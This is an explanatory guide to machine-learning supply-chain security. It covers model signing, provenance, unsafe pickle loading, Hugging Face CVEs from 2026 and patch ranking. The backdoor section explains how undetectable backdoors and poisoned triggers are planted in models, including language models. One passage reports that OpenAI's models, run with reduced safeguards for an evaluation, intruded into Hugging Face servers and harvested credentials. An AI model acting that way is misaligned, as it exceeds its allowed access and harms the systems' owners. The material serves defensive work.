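OMS works with ordinary keys and certificates, but a company that uses them has to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by tying each signature to an account. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training job proves its identity with a token from a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. It records both the certificate and the signature in an append-only log. The job stores proof of the log entry with the model, so anyone can still verify the signature after the certificate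 expires.

The verifier has to specify whose signature it expects. IBM, which signs its Granite language models on an experimental basis, publishes a verification command that names both the IBM account and the identity provider. For an automated pipeline, the signer can be a specific workflow in a code repository. A signature from that workflow is more informative than one from an engineer's personal account, because it shows that the model came through the company's normal process.

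*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the signature just before the server loads the weights into memory. A check at upload can't detect changes made later on the server's disk.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool that automates this last check in Kubernetes, a system for running containers on a cluster. If verification fails, the model server doesn't start. The article describes the tool as an early proof of concept. The tool checks only workloads that have a certain label when they are created. If an engineer forgets the label, the tool skips the check without warning, so the company should also configure its cluster to reject model servers without the label.

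### A manifest with one altered file

Suppose the support assistant's weights are in three files, and an intruder changes the second file after the company signs the model. The hashes below are invented and shortened; a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed at load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | 4e1a… | 4e1a… | Match |
| weights-2 | 9b07… | c352… | Mismatch |
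| weights-3 | 71fd… | 71fd… | Match |

The server should reject the whole model, even though two files are intact. It would do so even if the intruder had changed only one weight.

The intruder could try to cover this up by writing c352… into the manifest, but the company's signature would then no longer match it. The intruder could sign the new manifest from another account, which works if the server is configured to accept a valid signature from any signer, or delete the signature, which works if the server accepts unsigned models. The intruder could also add a fourth file, which the comparison will catch unless the file is in a folder that the verifier ignores. IBM's command ignores two items that belong to the version-control system, and a company should keep its own list of ignored items about as short.

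A reviewer can test all of this in an afternoon by changing one byte of a signed model in the staging environment, signing a model from an unapproved account, and removing a signature. The server should refuse to start each time.

### Who published it, how it was made and whether it is safe

A signature shows who vouched for a model file. It doesn't show how the model was made or whether it is safe, although people often treat it as evidence of either. Attestations and AI bills of materials describe how a model was made. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or checked an artefact. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security framework, defines a standard attestation for provenance. According to e3-core's *slsa.provenance*, the documentation for a software library that implements this attestation, it lets users check that an artefact was built as expected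 and lets others rebuild it. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that a system contains.

| Question | OMS signature | SLSA provenance attestation | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published this file? | Answers it, if the verifier knows which signer to expect | Identifies the system that built the file, which may not be the publisher | Names a supplier, but proves nothing unless signed |
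| How was it made? | Doesn't answer it | Answers it, as far as the build system recorded the inputs | Lists the ingredients but not the steps |
| Is it safe? | Doesn't answer it | Doesn't answer it | Doesn't answer it, but helps to find models that contain a component later found to be bad |

The documents complement each other and can share a file format, as ralphbean points out in the GitHub issue *OMS model signature and other attestations*. The company could store all three with each version and link them through the root hash.

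Any of these documents can contain false statements. CoSAI recommends treating each attestation as a claim by a named party. The user decides which parties to trust, checks their signatures, and stops trusting any party found to have lied. The same method works for claims about quality, such as benchmark scores, although a signed score from a poor test is still a poor measure of quality.

If data scientists write and sign the provenance records for their own training runs, a dishonest one can leave out a dataset. The training platform should therefore produce the record from an account that the data scientists can't use. Tan and colleagues argue that SLSA and Sigstore largely leave out where training data came from and how one model descends from another, so the payments company would have to add the hashes of its dataset manifest and base weights itself.

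### How a valid signature can mislead

If the fraud ring's payments enter the training data before the weekly run, the company will train a backdoored classifier and sign it. Every check will pass, because nobody altered the file after training. CoSAI cautions that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Ordinary software has the same weakness. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software, intruders inserted their code during the build and the company's own process then signed the result, although CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of leaked signing keys. Signing still helps afterwards, because investigators can trust the records of which versions were trained on the bad payments.

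A stolen signing key lets a thief publish models in the company's name. The company can revoke the key, but then it has to work out which existing signatures are genuine. Without a reliable record of when each signature was made, it may have to check and re-sign every version. Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but an attacker who takes over the training workflow's account can still obtain a certificate and sign a model. This leaves an entry in Sigstore's log. The company releases 52 classifiers a year, so a fifty-third entry should raise an alarm if someone monitors the log. Sigstore's signing software documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A company that doesn't want its account names and release times in a public log can run a private Sigstore instance, but it then has to protect that log from its own administrators.

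An attacker may be able to put an old model back into service without forging anything. Suppose the company replaced version 14 of the classifier because fraudsters had learned to evade it. The signature on version 14 is still valid, so someone who can move the "production" label can reinstate it, and rehashing the files won't reveal the problem. The company needs a second signed statement that identifies the current version and has an expiry date, so that an attacker can't keep replaying an old statement. The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, works this way. Sigstore uses it to distribute the keys needed to verify signatures, but those keys don't identify the current classifier. The company also needs a way to roll back deliberately during an incident, for example by letting two named people sign a statement that makes version 14 current again.

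### Why inspection cannot replace provenance

Examining each model for backdoors can't fully replace these records. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such examination can't detect every backdoor if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm returns an accurate model, but the firm can get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

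The first method hides a signature checker inside the model. The checker tests whether one part of each input is a valid signature on another part. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When an input does contain one, the checker sets the output. Without the attacker's private key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the proof covers only attempts to find such inputs. Someone who reads the network's structure might notice the checker, which the researchers did not try to hide.

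The other method works even against a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm but draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input reverses the model's decision. Distinguishing these numbers from properly drawn ones would be at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and base encryption on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for another simple network, under a different assumption.

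This stronger result covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, whereas most neural networks in use have many layers and training adjusts all of them. The researchers call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The result doesn't cover a fraud classifier built from decision trees, although the signature method does.

Later work extends the idea to more realistic models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, add a faint pattern to some weights of a trained image classifier and cover it with random noise. They prove that no efficient test can tell the altered model from a clean one with similar noise, assuming that it is hard to detect a faint signal confined to a few unknown coordinates of noisy data. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than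 93 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that Choudhary and colleagues describe as still impractical.

Provenance records can expose the attack by Choudhary and colleagues even if no one finds the backdoor. A defender who has only the altered file can't tell that anything is wrong, but one who knows the original's hash can see that the file has changed. Provenance also helps against tampering with random numbers if the record covers them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that even a proof of correct training isn't enough unless the client also certifies the randomness. If the training job reads its initial weights from a file that an attacker prepared, a second run from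 that file will reproduce the backdoor. The company should record the seed and the generator, and whoever repeats the run should generate the random values afresh.

Despite these proofs, defenders can still find some backdoors. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training then has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with the theory. The result applies fairly well to the fraud ring, which can submit payments but can't change the weights. But its practical value is limited because the defender first needs a good sample of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. Kaneko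 suggests collecting triggers through red teaming or after an incident. For one family of trigger rules, labels from an existing method of reconstructing triggers were also good enough, but only up to moderate complexity, and the number of extra examples needed grew with the complexity of the rule.

The company therefore can't rely on inspection alone for an outside supplier's model. Provenance doesn't prove that the supplier is honest, but it narrows the question to whether the company trusts particular people, datasets and machines.

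### A release gate that checks the evidence

Records and signatures only help if something stops a model that lacks them. Tan and colleagues propose a release gate that every artefact must pass before it enters training, fine-tuning or production. It performs these checks:

- It checks the file format and rejects formats that can run code during loading.
- It verifies signatures and provenance attestations where they exist.
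- It scans software packages and model files for known signs of malicious code.
- For high-risk artefacts, it can also use reports from other security tools, such as an unexpected network connection during a trial run.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact and records the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signature and comes in a format that can run code, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team can convert the file to a safer format or obtain better evidence. If a trial run reveals suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the model.

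Tan and colleagues haven't tested the gate. Their four-page paper, published in March 2026, sets out a plan to try it on compromised packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and backdoored models. They plan to measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. They also plan to count the harmless models the gate stops, which will matter just as much because a gate that quarantined everything would have perfect coverage. They acknowledge that static scans can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

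The idea is still sensible, since each check already exists in some form. The payments company could block any model with a wrong hash, an unapproved signer or a withdrawn version number, and quarantine any model whose record lacks a dataset hash. Exceptions will be harder to handle, because someone will want to override the gate when it delays the weekly classifier. The company should decide in advance who may override it and log each override. A reviewer should ask for the last ten overrides, because frequent ones suggest that staff have stopped taking the gate seriously.

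### How many published models carry this evidence

Some large publishers now sign their models. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype with the model hub Kaggle, in which the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload. Signing this way takes almost no effort, but it can't detect tampering that happened before the upload.

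None of these sources gives the number of models with an OMS signature across all hubs. *modelvet*, which presents a tool for checking downloaded models, calls such signatures "essentially unadopted" on Hugging Face but gives no figures.

The best measurements are older and concern a different kind of signature. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that only 20.2 percent of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 50.2 percent on PyPI (Python packages), 68.5 percent on Maven (Java packages) and all of those on DockerHub, which provides its own signing tools. Hugging Face's signatures covered individual changes to a model's files, so one model could combine signed and unsigned changes. The study also found that nearly everyone signs on Maven, which requires it, while news of major attacks had no visible effect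 on signing in any of the registries. The payments company should therefore make its registry reject unsigned models, since asking engineers to sign them probably won't be enough.

Evidence about bills of materials is similarly indirect. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate them for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It therefore measures how much information publishers provide, not how many supply a bill of materials themselves. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. About 73 percent of the generated documents listed a licence, 39 percent listed a dataset and 17 percent described technical limitations. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful. Several fields, including information about training, were empty in every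 document, which may be partly due to limits on what the tool can extract.

The company may well find that the base model for its assistant has no signature and no list of training data. It can still hash the files when it first downloads them, compare the hashes with any that the developer publishes elsewhere, and sign the files as a set under its own identity. The company can use that signature to detect any later change to the files, but not to determine what happened to them before the download.

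## Loading model files without running hostile code

The payments company can safely hash a base model it has just downloaded, because hashing only reads the bytes. Loading the model is riskier because some model files contain code that runs when software loads them, and some models come with separate code that the loading library runs. Either kind of code could send passwords to an attacker before anyone uses the model.

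### How opening a model can run a program

Programmers often save Python objects with the language's standard pickle module. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), some of these instructions import a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Machine-learning libraries use this legitimately, for example to call a function that reads weights back into memory. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and ordinary pickle loading accepts any function that Python can import, including one that runs system commands. An attacker can therefore run hostile code without exploiting a bug in pickle.

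Programmers have known since at least 2011 that loading a pickle file can run hostile code, yet the format remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 21 percent offered no other format. Researchers have found pickle models on the site that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the computer that loads them.

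Code shipped with a model's weights is a separate risk. A model with an unusual design may need its own Python files to describe how the weights fit together. Hugging Face's transformers library, a standard tool for loading language models, is supposed to run such files only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The code then runs with all of that user's permissions. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found files of this kind in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. These repositories include those of prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1.

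### Formats that hold only numbers

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores arrays of weights and has no instruction for calling a function. It has passed independent security audits and is the best default for the support assistant.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Publishers often leave an old pickle version in the same repository. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors. The loading library still reads a configuration file and may run code from the repository. The weights can also contain a backdoor, whatever their format.

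If a model exists only as a pickle file, someone has to convert it to a safer format, and attackers can then target the converter. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* describes how, in 2024, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer found a way to hijack models through Hugging Face's conversion service. This is still a good reason for the company to convert files itself.

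### Restricted loaders and scanners

PyTorch, a popular neural-network framework, saves models with pickle. Since version 2.6, it has loaded them by default in a "weights-only" mode, which permits only a short allowlist of functions needed to rebuild the weights. Most scanners instead use a denylist, searching for functions known to be dangerous.

Kellas and colleagues compared both approaches on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. They also tested their own loader, PickleBall, which analyses a library's source code to identify the functions its models need, then allows only those.

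| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that watches the model load | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch weights-only | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

Five of the models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its denylist, and three fetched their harmful content only while loading. ModelTracer flagged only four kinds of system call, so it missed models that read or wrote files. These miss rates come from a small set of real and artificial attacks. An attacker who tests a file against a public scanner before uploading it would probably evade detection more often.

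The restricted loaders stopped every attack, but they are inconvenient. In a separate sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4 percent had at least one model that PyTorch's weights-only mode refused to load. Library developers respond by turning the protection off, as the text-analysis library flair does, and users may never notice. PickleBall reduces the problem but still loaded only 15 of 51 models from one widely used image library. An attacker might also combine permitted functions to do harm, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

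Restricted loaders can also have bugs. CVE-2025-32434, a PyTorch flaw made public in April 2025, allowed a crafted file to run arbitrary code even with weights-only mode on.

Scanners for model files are little help with code shipped alongside the weights. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners, including ClamAV, PickleScan and ModelScan, on the repositories they had collected, and none flagged any of the code that would run during loading. These tools mainly inspect saved model files, so the lack of findings doesn't show that the code was safe. The company has to review the code itself or choose a model that doesn't need such code.

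### Safe modes that were not safe

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined software makers' security claims about loading models and whether those claims hold. They covered five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub). Only Hugging Face documented active scanning of uploaded models. The researchers then searched by hand for flaws in the "safe mode" of Keras and in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, both of which restore a complete model and are advertised as secure. They found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, all of which let a model file run arbitrary code.

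Both loaders describe models in JSON, a plain-text data format. A Keras file could still name almost any Python function as a "layer", and Keras would run it while assembling the model, even though JSON had seemed safer than pickle. After the developers limited which modules a file could name, the researchers used Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off from inside the file. For an older file format, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting without telling the user.

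Skops asks users to approve unfamiliar types of object before it loads them. Because of two flaws, a file could make Skops show a harmless name for approval but use something else when loading. In the third flaw, Skops silently switched to a pickle-based loader when it generated a model's documentation page. The developers of both libraries have fixed these flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe mode isn't really possible in Python and that "models are code".

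The team also uploaded its six exploits to Hugging Face, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face's final label was "unsafe" for three and "safe" for two, and one scanner never finished checking the remaining file. The two "safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported, so the company should treat a "no issue" result as meaningful only if the scanner supports the file's format. Hugging Face also labelled harmless Keras models that contained a custom Python layer "unsafe".

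These labels and option names affect how people judge the risk. Of the 62 people who answered the team's survey, 53 had loaded or shared models. Their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code turned safe mode on, and the number worried about arbitrary code execution fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's weights-only mode, average comfort rose from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number worried fell from 28 to 13. The sample is small, and the team recruited it through social media and personal contacts. Feeling safer with these options on is reasonable because they block the best-known attacks, but the flaws in Keras show that most respondents were wrong to stop worrying about code execution altogether.

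The company can avoid much of this for the fraud classifier if it uses XGBoost and saves the model in XGBoost's own JSON format, which contains no executable code and can describe only one fixed kind of model. XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for some cases in which training will continue elsewhere. To avoid pickle in those cases, engineers should save the training settings in a separate file.

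### The Hugging Face flaws of 2026

In 2026, researchers published several ways to bypass `trust_remote_code`, the option on which many companies base their loading policy. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in the transformers library. The library copied every field of a model's configuration file into its own settings, including an internal field that selects the code for part of the calculation. If that field named another Hugging Face repository, the library downloaded and ran Python code from it without warning the user, even with `trust_remote_code` off.

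The attack also required an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of affected transformers versions while the flaw was open, but only about 1.7 million of kernels. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to how many machines were exposed, although downloads don't equal machines. Pluto Security puts the affected versions at 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, because the vulnerable code didn't exist earlier. GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0. A company with a version before 4.56.0 should upgrade anyway.

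Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report. The public advisory followed 81 days later. Until then, the only public notice was a brief mention of "a security vulnerability" in the release notes, so a company that upgraded only in response to advisories would have stayed exposed. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) recorded a second flaw in transformers. The library read `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file when loading a LightGlue image-matching model, so an attacker could grant the permission that the user had refused.

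The July report concerned diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes three CVEs with the same cause. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step, so an attacker needed only to make the two steps read different data to evade the check.

| Flaw | Severity out of 10 | How code got past the check |
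|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The loader ran a file with an unexpected name that the check didn't look for |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | An attacker could change the repository between the check and the main download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check examined the wrong repository, or didn't run because the model was already on the local disk |

According to the maintainers' advisory for the first flaw, in GCVE's *GHSA-j7w6-vpvq-j3gm*, the configuration contained nothing suspicious and the loaded model worked normally, so testing the model's images would not have revealed the attack. The second flaw was harder to exploit because the gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds, but an attacker who controlled a popular repository could still have switched its contents back and forth and caught some downloads by chance. In July, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded a proof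 of concept for this flaw rather than active attacks, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026).

The third CVE matters most to a company with an internal model store. According to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), custom code in a local copy of a model could run without any check. Copying a model in-house therefore gave no protection unless someone inspected the copy. Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April, fixes all three CVEs by moving the check to the point where the library loads code.

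### Loading on an isolated machine

Each of these safeguards has failed at some point, so the company should load an unfamiliar model where hostile code can do little harm. Pluto Security recommends an isolated container with no credentials, no outbound network access and few file permissions. A disposable virtual machine provides stronger isolation, because containers normally share the host's operating-system kernel. The company must also block the machine's access to the cloud provider's internal service that issues temporary credentials, a step teams easily overlook.

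An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what an attacker can reach from a worker that is not fully isolated. Zaban and Shani recount that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploaded data. The intruder took control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards for an evaluation. In Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026), Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software firm Sumo Logic, recommends the "unglamorous" defences of limiting outbound traffic, separating networks and handling credentials carefully.

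Isolation limits the damage but can't prove that a model is harmless, because hostile code might wait a week or do nothing without a network connection. The production server therefore needs similar restrictions. The assistant's server has to receive questions and return answers, but the process that loads the weights doesn't need general internet access or permission to change the registry.

### Admitting an outside model

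The payments company can combine these defences into one procedure for the assistant's base model.

| Step | What the company does | What a reviewer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Pin | Chooses one exact revision of the model, and of any code it needs from elsewhere | Full revision hashes instead of a name such as "main" or "latest" |
| Copy | Downloads the files once, without loading them, into a quarantined part of the internal store | A list of files with hashes, and evidence that production servers can't download from public hubs |
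| Scan | Runs scanners, then compares the files and configuration fields with a list of permitted ones | Results for each file, with tool versions, and every unsupported format marked "not checked" |
| Convert | Turns any pickle weights into safetensors on an isolated machine, and removes leftover pickle and code files | Matching names, shapes and values for the weights before and after, and a final file list without pickle |
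| Test in isolation | Loads the final files and asks the model questions on a fresh machine without credentials or network access | Logs of file access and attempted connections, and proof that the network block works |
| Sign | Signs the tested files as one set | A signature on exactly those files, linked to the hashes of the originals |
| Release | Lets the registry accept the model only if the signature and records are in order | The approver's name, and a recent case in which the registry refused a model |

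Pinning the model to one revision would have prevented exploitation of CVE-2026-45804, because both downloads would have fetched that revision. But pinning the model alone may not be enough. Zaban and Shani found that the transformers library sometimes fetched a newer version of a model's code than the one it had first checked, so the code needs its own pin.

The permitted list in the scanning step is more useful than another scanner. A base model that the transformers library already supports needs safetensors weights, a tokenizer and a few configuration files, but no Python code. The company can reject everything else, including any configuration field it doesn't recognise. This would have stopped the malicious configuration in CVE-2026-4372 even before anyone knew about the flaw. If the company needs a model that comes with code, a developer should review that code and move it into the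 company's own repository.

Conversion to safetensors is the most dangerous step because the converter has to open the pickle file, so it should use PyTorch's weights-only mode. If the file won't load in that mode, the company shouldn't simply turn the protection off, because hostile code could then alter the weights during conversion, and comparing the values before and after might not reveal the change. Choosing another model is usually easier. Most major developers of open-weight models now publish safetensors files themselves, so the company can often skip conversion.

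A reviewer can test the whole procedure with a harmless pickle model that only writes a marker file when loaded. The scan or the permitted list should stop it. If the reviewer then waives those checks, the marker should appear only on the isolated machine, and the logs should record it.

The full procedure may take a day or two, which is reasonable for a base model that changes a few times a year. It is too slow for data scientists who want to try ten models in an afternoon, and they will probably work around it if they have no alternative. The company should give them an isolated machine for experiments and require the full procedure only before a model leaves that machine.

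## Finding and patching vulnerabilities in the platform

A harmless model file gives little protection if an intruder controls the server that loads it. The payments company's platform consists mostly of ordinary programs, such as experiment trackers and model servers, which have the same kinds of flaws as other software. A reported flaw usually gets a CVE number, a public identifier for one vulnerability in one product. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used.

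The company first has to list what it runs and find out which parts an attacker can reach. It can then compare its software versions with published advisories, rank the flaws it finds, patch or isolate the affected machines, and check that the fix worked.

### An inventory of the platform

| Component | What it does | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | Records training runs and often holds the model registry | Model files, run records and the server's cloud credentials |
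| Notebook server | Lets data scientists write and run code in a web page | The ability to run code, often with access to payment data |
| Training cluster | Runs training jobs on many machines | Computing power, training data and a way to alter new models |
| Labelling tool | Lets people label training examples | A way to change the labels |
| Model gateway | Passes requests to language models from several providers | Keys for those providers, and possibly customers' questions |
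| Model server | Loads weights and answers requests | The weights, and control over the answers |
| GPU driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | Possibly control of the whole machine from inside one container |

An architecture diagram will omit some of the programs the company runs, because a data scientist can start a notebook server in minutes and forget about it. Cloud bills, the cluster's list of running containers and a scan of the internal network should reveal most of what is missing. Each entry in the list needs to state the program's owner, exact version and network address, and whether it requires a login. It also needs to state the account the program runs under, because an intruder who takes over the program gets that account's permissions.

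Forgotten notebook servers are valuable targets because they are built to run code. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes an attacker who used the language model DeepSeek to automate part of a campaign. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, confirmed that the attacker used the flaw CVE-2026-39987 to run commands on 11 servers of Marimo, a notebook program.

### Finding what an attacker can reach

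For each entry, the company should try to connect from the internet, from the office network and from an ordinary container in the cluster. The last test is easy to forget, but it shows what an intruder could reach after breaking into any of the company's programs.

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, of which only 2 percent had an HTTP authentication gate. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 36,000 or so an attacker could exploit, since some may check a key inside the application and others may be public on purpose.

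Default settings are part of the problem. The software firm JFrog examined six popular open-source platforms for *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) and reported more than 20 CVEs to various makers. In the default configuration of three products, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, anyone who could reach the platform over the network could run code on it. These platforms are built to run users' code and didn't check users' identity, so an attacker didn't need a programming error. Their makers expect customers to install them on a trusted network or put a login in front of them. JFrog doubts that many customers do either, since people tend to assume that such a product has its own access control.

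Model gateways are another attractive target because they hold the keys to many other services. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, describe attacks that Microsoft observed on exposed AI systems, including gateways that run the open-source program LiteLLM. The attackers exploited gateways, harvested credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. Separately, a poisoned copy of the LiteLLM package can also compromise a gateway. In both cases, updating LiteLLM doesn't revoke keys that someone has already stolen.

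### Matching versions to advisories

A vulnerability scanner checks the versions in the inventory against public databases. OSV's *MLflow* (2026) describes a flaw in the experiment tracker MLflow. The entry gives the flaw's CVE number, three other identifiers, and a range that covers every version before 3.15.0. It also lists affected versions individually, but that list has only 22 items and leaves out 3.10.0, which falls within the range. A scanner that read only the list would miss the flaw in version 3.10.0. The company can test its scanner on a few versions the company knows to be vulnerable.

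The scanner also needs information about how the company uses each program. The same MLflow package may be on a data scientist's laptop and on the central server, but this flaw concerns the server. The scanner must also look inside container images and check GPU drivers separately.

An advisory may also never come, or come late, as it did for the transformers flaw that Hugging Face fixed in March. Regular updates deal with late advisories, but they do not help when a product's maker regards the dangerous behaviour as intended.

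Ray, a program that spreads computing jobs across a cluster, is the best-known case. It accepted jobs without a login, and a job can contain any code. CVE-2023-48022 records this as a flaw, but Ray's maintainers disputed it because their documentation says that Ray is only for a "strictly controlled network environment". JFrog calls this an unreasonable demand that very few users can meet. Attackers used the missing login in the ShadowRay campaign, which the security firm Oligo uncovered. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, which turned exposed Ray clusters into a self-spreading botnet.

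The maintainers were right that Ray has to run the code users submit, so no patch could remove that ability. But requiring users to log in would not have stopped Ray from running their code.

Scanners could easily miss this flaw. A version scanner normally looks for a release that fixes the problem, and the maintainers offered none. Some tools also leave out disputed CVEs. Most importantly, the same version of Ray can be safe behind a login and exposed to attack on the internet, so a scanner can't judge the danger from the version number. The company can test for exposure directly by submitting a harmless job, such as one that prints the date, from a machine that shouldn't have access. If the date comes back, an attacker could run code there too.

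JFrog divides the weaknesses of machine-learning platforms into two kinds. Inherent vulnerabilities come from a technology's formats and processes, such as model files that run code when software loads them. They get no CVE and no patch, so "either you know about them or you don't". Implementation vulnerabilities are programming mistakes that should get both a CVE and a patch. JFrog counts missing logins as implementation vulnerabilities, yet says that most missing logins never get a CVE. For patching, it is therefore more useful to sort weaknesses by whether a scanner will ever report them. The company should keep its own short list of dangerous behaviours for each product and check it whenever it reviews the scanner's results.

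### Ranking by exploitation and exposure

A scan of a whole platform may report thousands of flaws, far more than a team can fix at once. Organisations are falling behind even on the most urgent ones. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a scanner vendor, cites figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. They show that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and that the median time to fully resolve a flaw rose to 43 days.

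CISA (2026) responded in June with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US civilian agencies how to rank flaws. It asks four yes-or-no questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine over the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, as opposed to partial control?

The answers lead to a deadline. Tenable describes five levels, for which the table gives typical cases.

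| Case | Deadline |
|---|---|
| In the KEV catalogue, and gives total control | 3 days, with a check for earlier compromise |
| Not in the catalogue, but exposed, automatable, and gives total control | 3 days |
| Most other flaws in the catalogue | 14 days |
| Not exposed or in the catalogue, automatable, and gives partial control | 60 days |
| "No" to all four questions | Next system upgrade |

The company only has to answer the first question itself. CISA publishes its answers to the other three through its Vulnrichment project, which adds context and scoring to CVE records, as CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* explains. When CISA tried the method at one large agency, about 1 percent of the flaws fell into the three-day group and over 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Short deadlines are much more realistic because the team can put off most of the work.

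The directive doesn't bind private companies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation must follow. It also notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

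FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, is stricter. It tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't, and it treats the deadlines as upper limits. That seems the better default now that attackers use AI agents to write exploits.

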